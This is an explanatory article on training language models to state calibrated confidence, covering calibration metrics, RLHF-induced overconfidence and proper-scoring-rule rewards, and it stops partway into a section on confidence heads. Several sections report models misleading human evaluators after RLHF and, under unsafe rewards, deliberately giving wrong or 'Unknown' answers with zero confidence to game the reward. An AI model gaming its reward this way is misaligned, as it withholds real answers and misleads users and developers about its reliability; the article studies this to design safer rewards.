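# Training an AI Model's Stated Confidence Against an External Check of Accuracy

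## Accuracy, confidence and the outside check

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state how likely an answer is to be right. Developers can train these probabilities by comparing them with a separate check of the model's answers to many questions, then adjusting the model until the probabilities match how often the answers are right. The check may be an answer key, a software test suite, the outcome of a real event, a search through documents or a second model that grades the first.

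Suppose a patient asks a model whether a certain antibiotic is safe to take with a blood thinner, and the model says yes, with 80% confidence. A pharmacist can check the answer, but no fact about these two drugs can confirm the 80%. That figure is accurate if about four in five of all the answers the model gives with 80% confidence are right. Training a model to state its confidence accurately therefore requires a large set of its answers, each reliably marked right or wrong.

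*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared models' confidence with their accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam, using the probability each model gave to its chosen option as its confidence. When GPT-4's confidence averaged 0.96, 93% of its answers were right. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right 55% of the time at similar confidence, so a patient could not have told the two models apart from that number alone.

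### Measuring a stated confidence

A model's confidence, or credence, in an answer is the probability, from 0 to 1, that it gives to the answer being correct. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.7 are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse.

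In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish three sources for an estimate of a model's confidence: the probabilities it computes for each piece of text, the confidence it writes out in words or figures (verbalized confidence), and behavior such as hedging or refusing. One of these can be well calibrated while another is not, and users normally see only the text.

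An example shows how the usual measures work. A model answers ten medical questions. It states a confidence of 0.9 for five answers, four of which are right, and 0.6 for the other five, two of which are right.

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), group the answers by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

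ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The 0.9 group has an accuracy of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1. The 0.6 group has an accuracy of 0.4 and a gap of 0.2. Each group has half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 0.9 confidence, the squared difference is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.6, it is 0.16 for a right answer and 0.36 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

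AUROC, the standard measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. AUROC is therefore 17/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

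If the model gives the same ten answers but writes 0.6, its average accuracy, beside each one, all ten fall into a single group whose accuracy is also 0.6, so the ECE is zero. The patient with the blood thinner can't use that number to tell a sound answer from a dangerous one. The table compares both cases with a model that keeps the original ranking but writes accurate numbers.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
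|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.6 on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 on five, 0.4 on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The constant model has a better ECE than the original. AUROC favors the original but doesn't penalize it for stating confidence that is too high. The Brier score penalizes both overconfidence and failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it ranks the three models sensibly. It is also a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one.

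Ten answers are far too few for a reliable ECE figure. Even a model whose 0.9 answers are right 90% of the time has a 41% chance of getting at least one wrong in any five of them. Methods also vary, so ECE figures are much safer to compare within a study than between studies. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten groups and counted only the model's top choice. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, divided the scale into ten equal widths and counted all four options of each question.

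Developers of the largest models rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Much of the evidence therefore comes from smaller open models that outside researchers can test and retrain.

### What human feedback teaches

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then adjusts the policy, the model that writes the answers, to produce answers the reward model scores highly, so accuracy affects training only to the extent that raters can recognize it.

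Human evaluators often cannot tell when a model is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often evaluators misjudged a model's output before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On programming tasks, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after training, and they accepted more wrong programs as correct. On question answering, more evaluators accepted wrong arguments with complete confidence.

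Raters who cannot check a claim still react to how it sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found a bias against doubt in public sets of human preference data, rather than the reward for confidence that is commonly described. Expressions of doubt appeared more often in rejected texts than in chosen ones (5.02% against 4.47%), but emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in the rejected texts. A reward model built on such data gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The practical effect is much the same as rewarding confidence, because people hear a plain statement as a confident one. In a trivia game, participants relied on plain and emphatic answers alike nearly 90% of the time.

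Reward models favor answers with higher numerical confidence scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse answers and attached random confidence scores to them, either 7 to 10 or 0 to 3 out of ten. For the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the version with a high score to the version with a low one, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair.

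They then trained two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In one version, some of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, but the reward model was unchanged. When Llama3-8B answered with written reasoning on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, its ECE rose from 0.44 to 0.55 and its accuracy fell from 41.7% to 40.8%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, and so rose from about 0.86 to 0.96.

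Ordinary PPO, without the confidence prompts, gave a less clear result. For Llama3-8B, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes the mechanism from its own reinforcement learning experiments, saying that higher accuracy automatically closes part of the gap between confidence and accuracy without fixing the calibration problem. Leng and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fit this well. Accuracy with written reasoning rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, but accuracy and ECE add up to nearly 1 both before and after, so the model was apparently stating close to full confidence throughout. AUROC stayed near chance, at 0.51 and 0.52.

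Leng and colleagues also tried to correct the bias without an answer key. One method retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The other adjusted the reward based on whether an answer scored above or below the recent average. On TruthfulQA, these methods reduced ECE to 0.43 and 0.33, but AUROC was only 0.57 and 0.52. The model stated lower confidence, but its confidence was not much better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Both methods still use human preference as a proxy for correctness, so a wrong answer that fools the raters will get high stated confidence under either.

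OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* showed the broader pattern in 2023. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the pre-trained GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was significantly worse after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on six open models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE. For the larger Qwen3 model, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.14. These comparisons cover post-training as a whole, which mixes worked examples, human preferences and sometimes automatic checks, so they cannot measure how much of the worsening is due to raters.

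Some of this damage is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model's option probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but that flattening them all by one fixed factor largely corrected the problem on three tests. The probabilities were too extreme, but they still carried useful information about which answers were right. This kind of correction needs access to the probabilities, though, and it can do little for a model that writes "95%" beside every answer.

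### Why a reward for correct answers is not enough

When an answer key replaces the raters, their tastes no longer affect the reward. The simplest form of this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now the standard way to train models that reason at length. An answer earns 1 if the automatic checker accepts it and 0 otherwise.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward neither penalizes guessing nor accounts for confidence. Suppose the drug question were multiple choice with four options, and the model had no information about which was right. A blind guess would receive 0.25 on average, while "I don't know" would receive nothing. A correct guess would receive the same reward as a well-founded answer. A model that writes "20% sure" would also receive the same reward as one that gives the same answer and writes "99% sure".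 The reward therefore does nothing to bring stated confidence in line with accuracy, and in practice stated confidence tends to drift upward.

Public benchmarks also give developers who want a high ranking a strong reason to train models that always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations behind popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

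### The training loop

The remedy is to let the checker's verdict bear on the confidence as well as on the answer. In outline, the loop runs as follows:

1. The policy answers a question, for example that the antibiotic is safe with the blood thinner.
2. A checker compares the answer with something outside the model, such as a drug reference.
3. The comparison yields a label, 1 for right or 0 for wrong.
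4. The model also supplies a confidence, say 0.8, without seeing the label. It may write the number out, or a small added network called a confidence head may read it from the model's internal states.
5. A scoring rule compares the confidence with the label. Under the Brier score, 0.8 costs 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.
6. An update changes the model slightly so that similar cases will score better, and the loop starts again with another question.

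The checker marks each answer only as 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The model learns to state probabilities between the two because it cannot predict which answers will get which mark. Suppose it is right six times in ten on questions of a certain kind. Stating 0.8 each time gives an average loss of 0.28, while stating 0.6 gives 0.24, so repeated updates push the stated confidence down toward 0.6. If the model can find features that separate its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones, it can reduce the loss further by giving them different probabilities. Training of this kind can therefore improve discrimination as well as calibration.

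The checker normally plays no part after training. The patient gets a confidence number that the model has learned to produce on its own, and how reliable that number is depends on how good the training labels were and how closely the new question resembles those used in training.

### Origins in 2022

Two studies from 2022 established the approach. In the first, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answers to arithmetic questions, either as a percentage or as one of five words. A program checked the answers against the correct ones. The researchers measured how often GPT-3 was right on each type of problem and used that rate as the target confidence for every question of that type, with about 10,000 examples in all. They acknowledged that this method is crude. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could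 get a low target because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

The model was trained on addition and subtraction and tested on other kinds of problem. On questions with several acceptable answers, its written confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training set. On multiplication and division, its written confidence did no better than the constant, scoring 0.155 compared with 0.153.

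Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, labeled each question separately. They drew 30 answers per question from the model. If 20 were right, the training data held 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know", and an added output on the network learned to predict the mark. This output gives a confidence before the model answers the question. On trivia questions held back from training, their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. They also tested a method that needs no extra training. They showed the model one of its own answers and asked for the probability that it was true. Larger models did better at this, and showing the model several of its other attempts first helped in most cases.

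Both groups trained the model to imitate a target confidence, which they set by measuring how often the model was right or by counting its right and wrong answers. Lin and colleagues considered reinforcement learning, with a reward based on a proper scoring rule, more principled and flexible, but they used supervised training because it was easier to run through OpenAI's interface.

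## Rewards that make an honest probability the best answer

A reward based on a proper scoring rule, which Lin and colleagues thought more principled, needs no target confidence. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are two widely used rules of this kind.

### Why honest confidence minimizes the Brier score

Take an answer that has a chance p of being right, and a model that states a confidence of q. The Brier score charges (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The average charge is

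p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the stated confidence q. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the average penalty is lowest when the model states its honest confidence, p. Stating 0.8 when p is 0.6, for example, adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the average penalty.

The squares are essential. Without them, the penalty would be the gap between confidence and outcome, which is 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one. At p = 0.6, the average penalty would then be 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating 1. Training on this penalty would push every confidence above one half up to 1 and every confidence below it down to 0.

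Damani and colleagues point out that a predictor with limited information or computing power can be uncertain about the answer on the antibiotic even though that answer is already either right or wrong. In practice, p is the share of right answers among all the cases that look alike to the model, and no one can observe it for a single question. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for using reinforcement learning. Supervised training would need an artificial estimate of p as its target, while a scoring rule needs only a right-or-wrong label for each answer.

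### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Both are zero at best and negative otherwise. The average reward is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). The slope is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and negative when q is above p, so honest confidence is again the best choice.

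The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 99% confidence gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 99.9%, the penalties are 0.998 and 6.9. At 100%, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so anyone who trains with the logarithmic score has to cap the penalty.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues cap the penalty by keeping the confidence between 0.001 and 0.999. (Their main text describes this correctly, but the formula in their appendix puts the cap for wrong answers on the wrong side, which would still allow the logarithm of zero.) The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the researchers rescale the reward to between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, a "5" earns 0.80 whether the answer is right or wrong, while a "10" earns 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Moving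 from 5 to 10 therefore gains 0.2 or loses 1.8, which raises the expected reward only if the answer is right more than nine times in ten. The paper compares this to a betting game in which a higher confidence is a larger bet.

The model first writes its answer, and training then holds that answer fixed and adjusts only the confidence that follows. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, this cut the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Other small models also improved but ended less well calibrated, with ECE falling from 0.53 to 0.15 for Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.32 to 0.09 for Gemma-2-9B.

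### Scoring every possible number at once

In reinforcement learning, the model writes one number, receives a reward for it and becomes slightly more or less likely to write it again. Learning from one sampled number at a time is noisy. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the labels are known, a developer can use the scoring rule directly as a training loss and reach the same optimum without that noise.

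For written confidence this takes an extra step, because a language model does not produce a single value of q. It produces a probability for each token, or piece of text, that could come next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, make use of all these probabilities. After the model has answered, their method reads the probability wᵢ that the model gives to each whole number i from 0 to 100, scaled so that the 101 probabilities add up to 1. The loss is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its number from this distribution:

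loss = Σ wᵢ × (outcome − i/100)²

Suppose the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "50" a probability of 0.3. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. If it is right, the loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.08. Training adjusts all 101 probabilities together after each answer.

By the same algebra as before, the number i has an average loss of (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p). The total loss is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to p, such as 67 for a chance of 0.667. Li and colleagues prove this. Their method needs one answer per question and a right-or-wrong label, not the repeated sampling that Kadavath and colleagues used.

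The results varied widely between models trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one text. On held-out questions from the same set, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model. The theorem covers all three models, but it only identifies the best possible confidence and does not guarantee that training will reach it.

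### Deriving the reward from a choice between answering and declining

Asking how sure a model should be before it answers also leads to a Brier-type reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposed telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points at t = 0.75.

The penalty makes t the break-even point. An answer with a chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore beats declining exactly when p is greater than t.

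Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train on this rule directly. They drew a random threshold t for each question, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a difficult US school competition. The threshold hardly affected the model's behavior. The model declined to answer too often even at t = 0, where a mistake carries no penalty, and often scored below a model trained on correctness alone. Its ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as the threshold rose, and it still gave some wrong answers at t = 1.

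Their explanation is that random thresholds make the training signal too noisy for the model to learn one coherent policy, because each attempt gives feedback at only one threshold. Large penalties may have made this worse. A threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.99 on about one question in a hundred. A wrong answer then loses more than 99 points, while a right answer never gains more than 1. These were preliminary runs of 60 steps on one small model, so they do not rule out the approach.

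Alternatively, the model can state a confidence q, and software can apply the threshold t afterward, showing the answer if q is at least t and withholding it otherwise. The training reward is the average result over all thresholds. Before averaging, Wu and colleagues rescale the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and declining earns 2t − 1. This leaves the break-even point at t and keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

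With t spread evenly from 0 to 1, the software shows the answer for thresholds up to q and withholds it for the rest. The thresholds above q contribute the integral of 2t − 1 from q to 1, which is q − q². The thresholds below q contribute q if the answer is right and −q if it is wrong. The totals are

right answer: q + q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q + q − q² = −q²

The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, minus the Brier penalty. It can be read as the average benefit of a single stated confidence to users with every possible tolerance for error. These users range from someone who wants an answer about a blood thinner only if it is 95% certain to someone who is happy with a 30% guess in a pub quiz.

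Besides an even spread of thresholds, Wu and colleagues tried one that gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produced a capped logarithmic reward. They then measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the model could withhold answers, averaging over all thresholds and taking the logarithm. On BeyondAIME, another set of hard mathematics problems, their small model gained 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. The measure compares each model with its own results when it answers everything, so a higher gain does not mean the model solved more problems.

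### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Bani-Harouni and colleagues protected accuracy by holding the answers fixed. A developer who wants to improve the answers and the confidence in the same training run cannot do that, and using the Brier score as the only reward is then dangerous. If the model states its confidence honestly, its average penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is right. This penalty is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, and a certainly wrong answer is much easier to produce.

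Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and continued its training with the Brier score as the only reward. Accuracy fell to zero. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score and a perfect ECE.

Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds the correctness reward back:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

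Correctness is 1 or 0, so this is the same reward that Wu and colleagues derived from thresholds. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. Averaging over right and wrong answers gives

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

Both parts of Damani and colleagues' theorem follow from this expression. First, for any given answer, the average reward is highest when q = p. Second, the average reward at that confidence is p², so an answer that is more likely to be right has a higher average reward. Improving an answer from a 50% to a 60% chance of being right raises the average reward from 0.25 to 0.36. On their project page, Damani and colleagues describe the safeguard more simply, saying that a wrong answer never earns more than a right one. Right answers earn between 0 and 1, and wrong answers earn between −1 and 0.

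### RLCR on the task it was trained for

Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. The model therefore had good reason to be more confident on some questions than on others. It wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence from 0 to 1. The checker accepted only an exact match with the answer key.

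The training algorithm, GRPO, draws several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table compares the model trained with RLCR to the same model before training and to a version trained on correctness alone.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
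| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much. The test sets had 500 to 1,000 questions, so sampling error alone is at least 1.5 percentage points. The gain in calibration is much larger than that. The model trained on correctness had an ECE equal to its error rate, as happens when a model states full confidence in every answer, and its AUROC was at chance.

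RLCR improved less at telling right answers from wrong ones than its ECE suggests. A model with 62.1% accuracy that stated 0.621 every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21. RLCR did use the whole range of confidence, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8, and its AUROC of 0.69 means that its correct answers tended to get higher confidence than its wrong ones.

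Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis of possible errors. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09 and its responses were less than half as long. When they asked the model trained on correctness to write the analysis, its ECE was still 0.34.

The paper also reports results for a simpler reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a mistake. Accuracy was 62.1%, the same as for RLCR, but ECE was 0.31. Because this reward has a single fixed threshold, it teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half.

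RLCR also worked on mathematics and on other models, though not always as well. Training with RLCR on 15,000 mathematics problems gave an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics tests, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward, with almost the same accuracy. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

### When a deliberate mistake pays

The theorem depends on the balance between the two parts of the reward. If the confidence penalty is too large, a model can earn more reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking.

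Adding the logarithmic score to a reward of 1 for correctness can make a surely wrong answer earn a higher reward than a real attempt. If the model honestly states its probability p of being right, its average reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5, that is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, while a surely wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that the wrong answer earns more whenever the attempt has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

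The Brier score causes the same trouble if a developer gives it too much weight. With k times the Brier penalty, honest confidence earns

p − kp(1 − p) = (1 − k)p + kp²

For k up to 1, neither term falls as p rises, so an answer that is more likely to be correct never gets a lower average reward. For k above 1, the first term is negative and outweighs the second when p is small, so the average reward drops below zero and stays there until p reaches (k − 1)/k. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest weight that avoids this problem. If a developer doubles that weight to improve calibration, an answer that is certain to be wrong gets a higher average reward than one with a small chance of being correct, or any chance below 50%.

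The table gives the average reward for honest confidence at several chances of being right.

| Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |

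A developer may want this effect. Tan and colleagues note that declining can be more responsible than speculating when a false answer would do harm. With k = 4, declining with zero confidence beats any answer that has less than a 75% chance of being right. That threshold might suit questions about drug interactions, but it works poorly for teaching a model to solve problems it does not yet solve reliably.

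### The general condition

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A reward is safe if it meets two requirements:

- f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal at every confidence between 0 and 1, and their common value is never positive.
- As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

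The first requirement ensures that no stated confidence earns a higher expected reward than the honest probability. It is another way of writing cf′(c) + (1 − c)g′(c) = 0. When the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, raising it slightly gains as much on right answers, on average, as it loses on wrong ones. Because the common value is never positive, the reward for right answers never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for wrong answers never rises. If the common value is always negative, the honest probability is the only best answer. Otherwise a dishonest number may earn just as much, as it does when only correctness is rewarded.

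The second requirement keeps the reward from favoring less accurate answers. The average reward for honest confidence is cf(c) + (1 − c)g(c). Given the first requirement, its slope is f(c) − g(c), the extra reward for being right. If the reward for being right is at least as large as the reward for being wrong at the lowest confidence, the same is true at every higher confidence, so the average reward never falls as the answers improve.

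The safety check therefore only needs to compare the rewards for right and wrong answers at zero confidence. If the penalty is k times the Brier score, a right answer at zero confidence gets a reward of 1 − k and a wrong one gets 0, so k can be at most 1. With the logarithmic score, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no finite correctness reward can offset it.

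If the average reward for honest confidence ever falls as the chance of being correct rises, that is a potential loophole, because a model can always make itself less accurate by replacing some of its answers with nonsense. Suppose honest confidence earns more on average at a 10% chance of being correct than at 25%. A model whose answer has a 25% chance can then write gibberish three times in five, state 10% every time, and earn the higher reward.

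The condition also connects the two derivations of RLCR's reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is a weighted average of the "answer only if you are more than t confident" rules, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. The amount for a right answer must be at least as large as the amount for a wrong one. Choosing a safe reward therefore mostly means choosing how much weight to give each threshold.

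The proofs assume that the model can state any number between 0 and 1, but restricting it to whole percentages does little harm, because the best answer is then one of the two whole percentages on either side of the real chance.

### Evidence that models find the loophole

Damani and colleagues first demonstrated the loophole in an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. When it was trained with the logarithmic version of the reward, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier version, its accuracy was 34.4%. But when they used the logarithmic version on HotpotQA, accuracy was 59.5% and they saw no sign of hacking.

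Tan and colleagues found hacking on ordinary question sets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards. One training set was a version of HotpotQA with two sources removed at random from each question, which made the question harder when the missing sources were relevant. The table shows accuracy on that set.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
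| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With twice the Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The algebra predicts this pattern, because a deliberate mistake raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 50%. The problem is easy to miss, since overall accuracy can rise during training while the model stops trying to answer the hardest questions correctly.

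The responses show the same behavior. The researchers picked three example questions from the last training step with twice the Brier penalty, each of which the model answered eight times. For one question, it named the same company every time, with 60% or 70% confidence. For another, it wrote "Unknown" or something similar every time, with 0% confidence. For the third, it gave up six times and guessed twice, with 60% or 70% confidence.

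Models do not always exploit a loophole in the reward. On DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, Qwen 2.5 3B fell to almost 0% accuracy with either of the two unsafe mixed rewards. On BigMath, which is easier for this model, doubling the Brier penalty lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Gemma 4 E2B lost accuracy on the modified HotpotQA with twice the Brier penalty but not with the logarithmic score, although the logarithmic score gives a stronger incentive to exploit the loophole. We can use algebra to work out which rewards are unsafe, but not to predict when a model will learn to exploit them during training.

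The logarithmic score can be made safe in practice. Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to about 0.19, which confined the loophole to confidences below 1/203. Their software allowed no confidence below 1/202, so the model could not reach the loophole. Its accuracy on the modified HotpotQA was then within half a point of that of the model trained on correctness alone.

Even a safe reward may give a model little reason to attempt hard questions. Under RLCR's reward, raising the chance of being right from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the average reward, compared with 0.10 under a reward for correctness alone. This may explain the results for Qwen3 4B, which declined to answer 27% of the hard questions in the modified HotpotQA before training. Training on correctness alone cut this to 6%, while training with RLCR's reward left it at 25%. Accuracy on those questions was 21.3% after training on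 correctness alone and 18.9% after training with RLCR's reward.

### Rewards that lean toward over- or underconfidence

All safe rewards that respond to confidence have the same best answer, q = p, but they differ in how much they penalize other answers. Under RLCR's reward, stating q instead of p lowers the average reward by (q − p)², so overstating and understating confidence by the same amount are equally bad. Tan and colleagues describe a range of safe rewards on either side of this one, from those that penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence to those that penalize it more.

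One reward at the cautious end gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It comes from averaging the original threshold rule evenly over all thresholds, without Wu and colleagues' rescaling. The large penalties at high thresholds keep their full weight, so this reward penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The rewards at the other end give more weight to low thresholds, where guessing is acceptable.

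The table shows the average penalty for stating 0.8 or 0.2 when the real chance is 0.5. The reward in the second row belongs to a family in which raising the setting k reduces the penalty for overconfidence.

| Reward | Cost of stating 0.8 | Cost of stating 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0 | 0 |
| Leaning toward overconfidence (k = 4) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| RLCR | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Leaning toward underconfidence (c and c + ln(1 − c)) | 0.16 | 0.07 |

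These differences matter because training usually stops short of the optimum, and the errors that the reward penalizes less tend to remain. Across four question sets and three small models, Tan and colleagues found that the models became less overconfident as the reward moved toward the cautious end. The one exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where some of the trained models broke the required answer format more than half the time.

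Some runs went wrong in a way that no choice among these rewards would prevent. Qwen 2.5 3B sometimes stayed at a stated confidence of about 10% for hundreds of steps, even as its accuracy improved, while its written analysis expressed high confidence in the same answers. The researchers think the model had confused a scale of 0 to 100 with one of 0 to 10, and that training then reinforced the mistake. When they repeated these runs, most behaved normally.

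Rewarding caution can also reduce accuracy. On medium-difficulty DeepMath problems, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 39.4% when trained on correctness alone, 38.0% with RLCR's reward and 22.6% with the most cautious reward. Tan and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty for overconfidence favors low-confidence responses early in training. These are more often wrong, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from. For the same model, ECE and the Brier score stopped improving at around the k = 4 reward in the table, which still leans slightly toward overconfidence. The harsher rewards therefore risked lower accuracy for little or no gain in calibration.

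## Where the confidence is computed: separate heads and stated numbers

RLCR trains the model to state its confidence as a number, using the same weights that produce the answer. A developer can instead leave those weights unchanged and train a separate network to estimate whether the answer is right. This choice affects whether the training can make the answers worse and whether the user sees the confidence.

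### Four ways to produce a confidence

Suppose the model answers the question about the antibiotic and the blood thinner, and a checker marks the answer wrong. The next step depends on whether the developer has a separate head compute the confidence or has the model state it as a number.

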